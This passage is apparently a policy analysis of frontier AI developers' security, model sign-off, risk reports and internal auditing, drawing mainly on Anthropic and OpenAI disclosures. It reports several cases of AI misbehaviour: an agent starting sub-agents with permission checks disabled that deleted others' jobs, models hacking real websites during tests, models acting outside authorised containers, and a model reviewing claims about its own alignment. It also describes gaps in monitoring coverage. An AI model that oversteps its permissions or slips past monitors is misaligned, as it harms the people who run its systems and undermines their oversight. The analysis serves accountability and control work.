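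Anthropic had already conceded much of this in its August 2026 risk report. According to Free Press Journal, the company acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. A company at SL3 would be expected to fall short against states. The admission about insiders is more serious because SL3 is supposed to protect against them, although RAND's examples, such as disgruntled employees, may be easier to stop than the insiders Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic also said that no leading developer had reached the required level of security, though it presumably can't inspect its rivals' defenses as it can its own.

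The phrase "just below" may understate the gap. RAND warns that extra effort against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. A company could implement nearly all of the 262 controls and still have its weights stolen because one copy was unguarded.

### What tighter custody costs

Rosen said better security would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. These measures could slow development. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, nonetheless thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

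Anthropic has published some details of the resources it has put into security. In an effort that began in April 2026, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

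The company announced a larger step on November 30, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes Amodei as saying the aim was to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, from the Associated Press, confirms the length of the delay and both reasons. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would be longer if Anthropic was not satisfied by January. Because alignment was one of the two reasons, it would be wrong to attribute all six weeks to securing the weights.

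Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. The company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial". He said the top US developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. On those figures, the delay could use up about a tenth to a quarter of the lead over China. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors were not alarmed, though other news may have contributed to the rise.

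Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much it reduces the chance of theft. Suppose that Anthropic is six months ahead, that a theft would erase the whole lead, and that the delay would shorten it by the full six weeks. Considering only the lead, the delay would have to cut the chance of theft by about 23 percentage points (6 ÷ 26) to break even. That is a large reduction to expect from six weeks of work. The case for the delay looks stronger when it includes the harm a stolen model could do and the protection the new defenses would give later models.

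These controls also slow down safety researchers, who need access to the most dangerous versions. If every request takes a week, someone will eventually keep a private copy that is not on the register. Companies can make this less likely by reserving the slowest controls for creating or moving copies, and by making it quick to use a model where it is already stored.

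## Internal sign-off on creating, using and releasing capabilities

Before a developer can control how a model is copied, it has to decide which copies should exist. It makes this kind of decision at least six times in the model's life: when it starts training, makes a version without safeguards, lets staff use the model, gives outside testers access, releases it, and retires it. Each decision exposes the model to different people, so approval for one shouldn't carry over to the next. For example, staff with permission to train a model should need separate permission to remove its refusals.

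### Six decisions about one model

Companies publish far more about how they approve releases than about the other five decisions. The table shows one workable arrangement for the developer in the earlier example, which kept eight versions of one model. In the table, the safety officer is an executive who doesn't run research or sales.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who approves | Who can veto | What they write down |
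|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Head of research | Chief executive and safety officer | Head of security | Expected abilities; where the weights will be |
| Make a safeguards-off version | Head of testing | Safety officer | Head of security | Purpose, users and destruction date |
| Let staff use it | Head of research | Safety officer | Any team that tested it | Test results and limits on use |
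| Give testers access | Head of testing | Safety officer | Head of security | Names, access route and expiry date |
| Release it | Head of product | Chief executive and safety officer | Board | Risk assessment, safeguards and objections |
| Retire it | Custodian | Safety officer | Internal auditor, if an investigation needs the copy | What to keep, and proof of what staff destroyed |

A veto lets one person stop a proposal that everyone else favors. It is most useful when held by people who will have to deal with the consequences, such as the head of security, who must protect whatever the researchers create. The record of an approval should identify the model version by its hash. Otherwise, staff could use the approval for one checkpoint to justify using a later, more capable one.

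Anthropic's published rules are less specific. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect in July. Under the policy, a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions" and reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships. The policy has no separate procedure for starting a training run, making a version of a model without safeguards, or destroying a model. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) did assess a version of Claude Opus 4.6 "with reduced refusals", but by then the version already existed.

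The company reviews models before wide internal use. It first gave Model 2 to parts of the company with better controls. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, this review was much shorter than the one before a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among key stakeholders. The evidence came mostly or entirely from older checkpoints, so reviewers approved a version that staff had barely tested. Mowshowitz suggests that the main review should perhaps come before widespread internal use, which may pose the greatest danger.

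The public finds out about internal models later, if at all. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analyzed. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, not when it first uses the model. The promise also covers only risks from misalignment and automated research, so a helpful-only version that could assist with a biological weapon wouldn't trigger it for that reason alone.

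Retirement usually means withdrawing a model from customers, not destroying it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Those weights still need a custodian and an entry on the register.

### Who decides at three companies

A capability threshold is an ability, defined in advance, that would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has four, covering known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and the automation of research. None covers hacking, although Mythos Preview's hacking ability was the main reason Anthropic restricted the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement, with two levels for each, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025)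 calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and also covers hacking.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies decide. They must accept a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before the company releases a model that has reached a threshold. In September 2025, the company extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

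OpenAI's board can reverse a decision. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive a risk report only after the two executives have approved it. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors. The board and the Trust must both approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. The extra approval makes sense because any company in a race can make that argument.

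All three companies allow themselves exceptions when rivals are less careful. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it says so publicly. Google DeepMind has said its adoption of its own measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

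Anthropic handles smaller exceptions mainly by disclosing them. If its practices depart from those described in a risk report, it must track noteworthy changes and generally include them in the next risk report. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly summary. At least one board member receives any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Sometimes the company changes the rule instead. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed testing. That may have been the right decision, but Anthropic still responded to a missed deadline by loosening it.

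### Astra and the "critical" threshold

On the night of August 6, 2026, after several days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Acting on this conclusion was important because a company that waited for proof would have kept working under the old safeguards while it collected more evidence.

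On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and devise attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without step-by-step human direction. The rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before release.

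OpenAI slowed Astra's release and limited access to the model's most powerful hacking tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI warned that the new safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. If the safeguards flagged an action, ChatGPT users might have to review it, while tasks run by programs connected directly to the model would stop.

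Two days later OpenAI released Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model OpenAI had ever broadly deployed. The threshold changed how OpenAI released the model but didn't keep it from the public. The safety of the release depends on how well the restrictions work, which OpenAI judged itself.

The case also exposes a problem with timing. Safeguards during development are supposed to protect a critical model while it is being built, but OpenAI learned of Astra's abilities only by testing a model it already had. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI said the preliminary findings had added urgency to its work on monitoring and containment throughout training. A sign-off before training relies on a forecast, so the developer should repeat the sign-off at set checkpoints.

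Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for similar reasons without having a hacking threshold, so a company can be cautious without one. But a published threshold lets outsiders notice when a company crosses it and does nothing.

### The risk report as a sign-off document

A risk report collects the evidence for a decision and records who accepted it. Anthropic's reports also explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, so a report can cover several models, and it often reviews a decision to use a model internally after staff have been using it for months.

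Anthropic practiced with a pilot report in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote it, two other named employees reviewed it, and the company published their review alongside one from METR. Under the current policy, internal experts write the draft and colleagues look for weak arguments and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then receive the report with the criticism, and after approving it they send both documents to the board and the trust. This arrangement is good because the directors can see the reviewers' objections as well as the final text.

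The policy lists reasons for redacting the public version, including legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. The two executives approve the report as a whole, but the policy does not specify who decides on each redaction. For Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covered Mythos Preview, the company showed the redacted passages to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to technical staff more broadly, and asked reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's review of the August report but made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

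Until July, Anthropic had to show the full report to everyone with regular clearance. Now it must show the full report to at least 200 employees, and everyone with regular clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. The company is growing, and having fewer people read the full report makes leaks less likely. But it also means fewer people could notice if a redaction hid something important.

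For the August report, Anthropic added a copy of Mythos 5 as a reviewer. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. The review found the section on misalignment largely faithful, but described one part as more reassuring than the full record supported. It also pointed out that a method for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed, and that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents.

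Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. A model has a conflict of interest when it reviews claims about its own trustworthiness, so its review can't replace human review. But the model raised specific objections, and the approvers let the report be published without full answers to them.

### From "very low" to "low"

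The August *Risk Report* (2026) raised Anthropic's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". The rating covers the risk that a model with access to important systems acts against its developers' intentions and makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The pilot report had rated a similar risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The February report used almost the same words, and the April update for Mythos Preview said "very low, but higher than for previous models".

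Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. The model's review of the draft disclosed that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic has not published who they were or what each side argued.

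Whether new surprises should raise a risk rating depends partly on what the rating is for. A rating that only states an argument's conclusion could stay at "very low" as long as the argument held. For a sign-off, the rating should also reflect the chance that the argument is wrong, because the approvers are accepting the actual risk, including the part their analysis missed. New surprises should then raise the rating even when nobody has found the faulty step.

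Mowshowitz thinks "very low" was never consistent with the report's own reasoning, which includes the claim that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. He leans toward "medium", but notes that none of these terms seems to have a strict definition. Without definitions, readers can tell that Anthropic thinks the risk has risen but not by how much. Rough numerical ranges would help, even if the company had little confidence in them.

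### Should the people who built it approve it?

Insiders know more than outsiders and can act faster, which helps with sign-off as well as auditing. OpenAI made a public announcement less than a day after reaching its conclusion about Astra, while Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a risk report. Insiders can also attach practical conditions to an approval, as Anthropic did when it limited the first use of Model 2. But knowing the system doesn't guarantee a sound argument. METR concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research.

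The approvers also have a stake in the outcome. A chief executive who delays a release may lose customers and investors, and the Responsible Scaling Officer works for the same company. Anthropic recognizes the wider problem of relying on insiders, and its recommendations for the most advanced systems call for controls on what insiders can do with them, "up to and including the company's CEO".

Amodei has answered critics by listing decisions that went against the company's commercial interests, including the delay of Mythos and very strict filters on biology. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them. The decisions are evidence that the approvers will sometimes give up revenue. But outsiders can't compare those decisions with the proposals that the same people approved, so they can't easily tell how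 often commercial pressure decided the outcome.

Another weakness is that a company can rewrite its thresholds. In May 2025, the month it first deployed models under its stronger "ASL-3" protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main biological threat came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. In May 2026 it changed the threshold for novel weapons from models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

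Much can depend on the details of a threshold, such as the one for automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. Progress compounds, so doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings a 9-fold improvement, a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

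In July Anthropic clarified how the threshold applies if other sources of progress slow down. Suppose yearly improvement would fall from ninefold to threefold without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace compared with a world without it, because a ninefold improvement equals two successive threefold improvements (3 × 3 = 9). Under the revised rule, this doesn't meet the threshold because the overall pace hasn't changed. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should catch the start of runaway acceleration, and that a steady trend may well stay steady.

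The definition is reasonable, but it affects when outsiders get to check the company's work. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a report covers a model past this threshold and is significantly redacted. The company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and can change what counts as crossing it. The trust can request a review at any time, but had not done so when the August report came out.

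Anthropic guards against self-serving changes mainly by requiring its board to approve them after consulting the trust, and by publishing a log of what changed. The research organization GovAI supports some of this flexibility, arguing in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. But it worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen rules, since otherwise nobody would dare write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for doing so when a model is about to cross the existing threshold. A company could set that bar by applying a looser threshold only to models it has not yet begun to train.

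Approvers also see only what staff submit to them. Anthropic overlooked the unfiltered contractor platforms in its February sign-off, and has since raised the biological risk rating it gave that month. A researcher who quietly fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals may never ask for approval. Anthropic plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for problems. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic is not close to finishing its planned measures for automated research, which include this one.

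A developer could start more simply by requiring a sign-off number on every register entry. The storage system could block anyone from saving or copying a version without one. This wouldn't catch someone working outside the approved systems, but it would make it much harder to create a dangerous version by accident or habit.

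## Auditing the company from inside

The people who approve a model usually have to rely on the teams that run its safeguards to tell them the safeguards are switched on. Internal audit gives the board a way to check. The auditors may be employees or hired specialists, but they don't build or operate the controls they examine. The profession dates from the 1930s, and listed companies, banks and public bodies now routinely have an internal audit function, according to Gomez and colleagues.

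A safety team tests models and builds filters, and a security team defends the company's computers. Both normally answer to executives, who set their priorities. The chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, reports to the board and proposes a plan of audits, usually for the next 12 months. The board approves the plan, so a head of research can't remove an awkward subject from it. The standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a global professional association, entitle auditors to see whatever records, systems and staff they need.

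Auditors also do different work from the security team. If the security team sets up an alarm for unusual copying of model weights, an auditor might copy a harmless file of the same size to see whether the alarm goes off and whether anyone responds. The auditor reports any fault but leaves the repair to the security team, so that auditors don't end up checking their own repairs.

AI developers have some elements of internal auditing. In 2024 Anthropic described plans for an Executive Risk Council to oversee and periodically review its security program, but executives were to sponsor the council. The company also has staff review its risk reports, beginning with the pilot by Bowman and colleagues. These reviewers start from a finished document, whereas auditors with their own plan can pick a subject that the document leaves out. As of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence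 that anyone was checking governance and controls across any entire frontier AI company.

### Eleven months without filters

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a failure of the kind internal audits are meant to find. In May 2025 it had begun deploying models with blocking classifiers, which screen conversations to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate the answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about.

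The cause was an exemption flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off blocking and stopped the classifiers' alerts from being logged, so no one was warned and there was no record of alerts to review later. An absence of alerts alone doesn't show whether users never ask about weapons or the alerts aren't being logged.

The raw transcripts survived, and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during the eleven months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems. Of the remaining 440, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people play the attacker to test a model, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful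 of conversations with possible harmful as well as legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

This is good evidence about the 62 but weaker evidence about the red-teaming. Anthropic admits in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That role would also have given the attacker a ready excuse to ask about weapons. If one of the 378 transcripts was theirs, a random sample of 30 had only an 8 percent chance of including it, and reading all 378 would not have taken long.

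Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarizes the reasoning that serious help with a weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. But one person can have many short conversations, and dangerous work can consist of many requests that each look harmless, as Anthropic itself says when it argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days. Grouping the transcripts by contractor would therefore be a better test than measuring the length of each one. Serious harm still seems unlikely, since nearly all of the contractors were presumably just doing their jobs.

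Anthropic also corrected its February risk report, which had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low". It now says the risk at the time was "low". (Clubic, writing in French, gives the revised rating as "low but not negligible".) Anthropic had examined the evidence on universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject, but contractors on its own platforms did not need one.

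The company deserves credit for finding the larger gap and publishing it. An outsider would have had trouble discovering an internal setting, and METR's outside review of the February report (METR, 2026) covered only the section on automated research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, and would not have expected Anthropic to disclose them all.

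However, insiders had the same access in February, when the gap was already about nine months old, and they did not assess the platforms. Reading the February draft more carefully would not have helped much, because the platforms weren't in it. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us".

It's unclear what finally led the company to look. In another case, Anthropic didn't discover that its models had hacked real websites during tests until events at OpenAI led it to review its old test runs, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*. Because of this, Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's routine monitoring would catch a misbehaving model.

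### Learning from a tip, or from the damage

An outside tip in April 2026 alerted Anthropic to the contractors who had obtained a key to Mythos Preview. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day, but the route had been open for several weeks before anyone at Anthropic knew about it. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data, although Mythos Preview had been running without biological filters on that route.

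This is probably the same event as the reported contractor breach of April 7. The timing fits, since the model was reachable for about two weeks and the tip came in April. Both accounts involve contractor access and no stolen weights. One describes a working login and the other a flaw in a data-collection platform, but they could both describe one break-in. Neither The Next Web nor the security commentary connects them, so an incident count for that month could be one or two.

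Anthropic discovered another problem only because something broke. An employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover all staff or all use of sensitive clusters.

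### What to audit

Gomez and colleagues divide possible audits into three levels, according to what the auditors examine.

A model-level audit tests the model and its filters, for instance by trying to get around the model's refusals. It gives the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities. But it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release, and goes out of date quickly as people invent new attacks. A system-level audit covers the infrastructure around the model, such as access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. IT auditors already know how to do much of this, and the findings stay current longer because infrastructure changes more slowly than models. However, it can establish only whether the company would notice a successful jailbreak, not how often jailbreaks succeed.

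At the governance level, auditors look at who makes decisions and what information they have. This is the cheapest kind of audit because it mostly involves interviewing people and reading documents, but a company can pass it while something is badly wrong. Equifax, the credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, when attackers got in through a known flaw it had failed to patch.

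Testing the classifiers would probably not have exposed Anthropic's eleven-month gap, because as far as anyone has reported, they worked wherever they ran. Checking that the right executives had approved the February report would probably not have exposed it either. Finding the gap required a system-level check of whether the classifiers ran on all of the traffic. A developer that can't audit at all three levels should probably start with the system level, especially as outside evaluators already do a good deal of model testing.

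Even system-level auditors would have needed to know that the platforms existed. Auditors choose their subjects from a list of everything they could examine, called the audit universe. If engineers write that list from memory, it will have the same gaps as their risk assessment. The company was paying vendors for the work of 50,000 people, so a completeness test based on the accounts department's invoices would have found the feedback platforms.

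### Employees or hired auditors

The second choice is who does the work. An in-house team knows the company, can follow up on repairs, and already works inside its security systems. The main problem is finding people, because few auditors understand frontier AI. The obvious recruits are the company's own engineers, who might then audit controls they helped build. Banks address this with cooling-off periods, during which new auditors don't audit their old department. A small AI company might struggle to spare auditors from that work.

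Hiring an outside firm to do all the auditing is quicker to arrange, and the firm brings tested methods and experience from other companies. Surveys also suggest that people trust outside assurance more. But the firm may have its own conflict of interest if it sells consulting or software to the company it audits. It also has to either take sensitive information outside the company or produce a weaker audit without it.

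Gomez and colleagues prefer a co-sourced arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company is responsible for the plan and brings in specialists for particular jobs. This combines inside knowledge with outside expertise but requires extra coordination. If an outside expert finds a fault and an internal auditor is supposed to track the repair, each may think the other is tracking it.

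The choice needn't be permanent. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018, moved to co-sourcing, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. An AI developer with no audit staff could do the same and start its first audits while it recruits.

Outside specialists also benefit from good internal work. For its review of the February report's section on automated research, METR received a nonpublic supplement that included an internal review and some of Anthropic's monitoring results. But METR then depended on what insiders had thought to examine.

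### How often to audit

Across industries, auditors typically review high-risk areas once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. This schedule is predictable and doesn't wear staff out, but it is slow for companies that release a major model about every 110 days, since they can release more than three between annual audits. Annual audits suit things that change slowly, such as the board's oversight of risk.

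Auditing every quarter or every six months keeps findings more current. But a formal audit takes weeks of preparation, interviews and reports, and much of that burden falls on the safety and security staff whose work matters most. Gomez and colleagues would reserve this frequency for the riskiest areas and for the period after a serious incident. On the feedback platforms, a quarterly audit would have found that the filters were missing within three months, after at most about 36 million exchanges at the average rate. An annual audit might have come in the first month or not until the eleventh.

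An ad hoc review responds to something unexpected, such as a new kind of jailbreak or a release without the required sign-off. It typically takes six to eight weeks and gives more limited assurance. It can also pull people away from fixing the problem that prompted it, so companies should use it sparingly.

In continuous auditing, software constantly tests controls and sends the results to the auditors. For example, a program could send every platform a daily test message that the biological filter should block, and alert the auditors if it got an answer. This would have exposed Anthropic's gap within a day if the program had covered the feedback platforms. Continuous auditing systems are expensive to build, handle a lot of sensitive data, and need auditing themselves, although a daily test message is cheap.

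Anthropic already monitors its internal traffic automatically, but unevenly. One monitor covers 25 percent of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of most other tool-use traffic. According to the security commentary, the hacking incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating all occurred in the traffic with 0.2 percent coverage. After a second filter removes false alarms, about 50 cases a week go to researchers. Because the company's own researchers use these monitors, they are controls, not an audit. An auditor could test them by planting fake incidents in each type of traffic and counting how many reach the researchers.

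### What auditors may see

Auditors can't give much assurance about what they aren't allowed to see. Gomez and colleagues use four categories of information, which the table applies to the missing filters.

| Information | Examples | What it might have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organization charts, policies, board minutes | Whether anyone was responsible for safety on the platforms |
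| Procedural | System documentation, designs of controls | That the exemption flag existed, and its intended use |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Whether contractors had ever seen the filter block an answer |
| Technical | Settings, logs, model outputs, weights | That the flag was on and no alerts were arriving |

The information becomes more sensitive further down the table. Organization charts are nearly harmless, so there is little reason to withhold them. System documentation could help an attacker get around a control. Interviews and incident records can be even more sensitive because they reveal how staff behave under pressure, including the shortcuts they take. They are also the only way to find out whether people follow written procedures. Audits of Boeing's 737 MAX program found a systematic failure to do so.

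Technical information is the most dangerous to share, but auditors seldom need all of it. An auditor could have found the missing filters with the platform's settings and permission to send a test message, without access to any model's weights. In a more sensitive case, OpenAI let Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, read the private reasoning of two of its models at a restricted rate and for a fixed period. Companies can also use a clean room, an isolated workspace that auditors can't copy anything out of.

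Documents alone can sometimes answer a narrower question. For example, METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain an open model to be dangerous, but did not run the model. The review gave some assurance about the method but none about the results. Auditors who can't see technical evidence should give only "limited assurance" and explain what they couldn't check. Otherwise, a board might treat a review of policies as proof that the controls work.

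Good access would also help a company answer outsiders' questions. Rep. Casar's office complained in September 2026 that Anthropic had not addressed its question about how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized container. An internal auditor should be able to produce that number or explain which missing logs make it impossible to count.

### A 24-minute review by Claude

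For the August report, Anthropic tried a much faster kind of internal check. A copy of Mythos 5 searched internal messages, documents and code for anything the draft misrepresented or left out. Anthropic published the review in the report's section on misalignment. The review did not cover biological weapons, so it did not test Anthropic's account of the missing filters.

The model first disclosed its conflict of interest. It found no statement that it thought the writers knew to be false, but its criticisms included repeated failures of a system for keeping certain material out of training and the complete redaction of an important incident.

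The failures in training matter because some of the material that leaked into it was evaluations. A model that has already seen a test may do well on it without being any safer. The model also argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version of the redacted incident, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

These are useful criticisms, and few people could search that much internal material in 24 minutes. But the reviewer was not independent. The reviewer, Mythos 5, was one of the models whose alignment the section assessed, so if the section was wrong about Mythos 5, the review would be unreliable too. Anthropic had also trained the reviewer, chosen what it could read and written its instructions. An internal auditor also depends on the company, but reports to a board and can decide to look at something else. Anthropic could reduce the problem by adding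 a model from another developer, though it would then have to show its internal messages to a competitor's system.

The instructions also limited the review to comparing the draft with what the company knew, and in February nobody preparing the report seems to have known about the missing filters. The same access would be more useful for a narrower search. A model could go through the code for every setting that turns off a safeguard or its logging, and list the traffic each one affects. Engineers could then test every item on the list without trusting the model.

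## Checking the register against what exists

An auditor can check a register against what exists in two directions. In an existence test, the auditor picks an entry, such as the one for V6, and looks for the file, while in a completeness test, the auditor picks a file and looks for its entry. Both terms come from financial auditing. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, includes existence and completeness among the claims a company makes when it publishes accounts.

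Auditors spend a lot of effort checking that a company's listed assets exist, because a company that wants to look rich has a reason to invent them. An AI developer has little reason to invent a dangerous model and is more likely to leave one out, through carelessness or to avoid awkward questions. Checking the register for missing models therefore matters more than checking that the listed ones exist.

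An audit of the US Air Force's records of equipment at a contractor's site in Florida shows how the two tests differ in practice. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports in *DOD Financial Management* (2026) that auditors sampled 58 of the 140 items on the Air Force's list and could not find 14 of them, because the contractor had returned them and nobody had updated the list. The auditors then picked 38 items they could see at the site and found that the Air Force had not properly recorded four. From the first sample, GAO estimated that about 24 percent of the list was wrong, with a range of 16 to 34 percent. It made no such estimate from the second. A random sample must be drawn from a complete list, and a completeness test is used when the list may be missing items.

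### Where to look for what nobody listed

A completeness test has to begin with evidence from outside the register, and the obvious source is storage. Auditors can list every file on the company's systems above, say, 50 gigabytes and look for any that have no entry. Someone hiding a model could split it into smaller files, so auditors should also add up how much each account stores.

Auditors can use network records to look for copies, because a large transfer leaves one at its destination. If two terabytes moved from the evaluation cluster to a researcher's server in March, auditors can check what is on that server now. Access logs can also help auditors find copies, because a program has to read a whole weights file to copy it. Each complete read should have an explanation, such as a server starting up or a scheduled backup. To find routes of access, auditors can check system settings and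 the list of keys that have opened a model.

Like the audit universe, the list of places to search may be incomplete. Auditors of the Navy found a warehouse of aircraft parts that was not on any inventory system, according to Federal News Network's *DoD audit uncovers tens of millions of dollars* (2019). So auditors of a developer should build their own list of storage locations from several records, such as cloud bills, equipment purchases and the addresses that appear in network traffic, and check where those differ from the company's list.

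### How many locations to check

Suppose the list is good, the company has 400 storage locations, and four of them each hold an unregistered copy of a model. An auditor has time to search 40 and picks them at random. The chance of missing all four copies is

(360/400) × (359/399) × (358/398) × (357/397) ≈ 0.655

Each fraction is the chance that one more copy is somewhere the auditor didn't look. The auditor therefore has about a 34.5 percent chance of finding at least one copy, and would probably find none.

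The IAEA, the international agency that inspects nuclear sites, uses a formula that works backward from the desired chance of detection:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of locations, D is the number that hold something wrong, β is the chance inspectors will accept of missing all D, and n is the number to check. For a 95 percent chance of detection, β is 0.05. With 400 locations and four hidden copies, 0.05^(1/4) is about 0.473, so n is 400 × (1 − 0.473), which rounds up to 211. The table shows the results for other cases. The IAEA commonly uses detection targets of 20, 50 and 90 percent.

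| Locations with a hidden copy, out of 400 | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | Checks for 90% | Checks for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7 | 23 | 29 |
| 4 | 64 | 176 | 211 |
| 1 | 200 | 360 | 380 |

Sampling is therefore a good way to find out whether a company is generally careless. If a tenth of its locations held unregistered copies, 29 checks would very probably find at least one. Sampling is much less likely to find a single unregistered copy, which matters because a thief needs only one.

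The arithmetic also depends on the auditor choosing the locations. If the company suggests which 40 to visit, or knows in advance which ones the auditor favors, a clean result means much less. Auditors can add locations that look suspicious, such as a server an employee set up shortly before resigning, but as the PCAOB points out, results from hand-picked items can't be projected to the rest.

### When to scan everything

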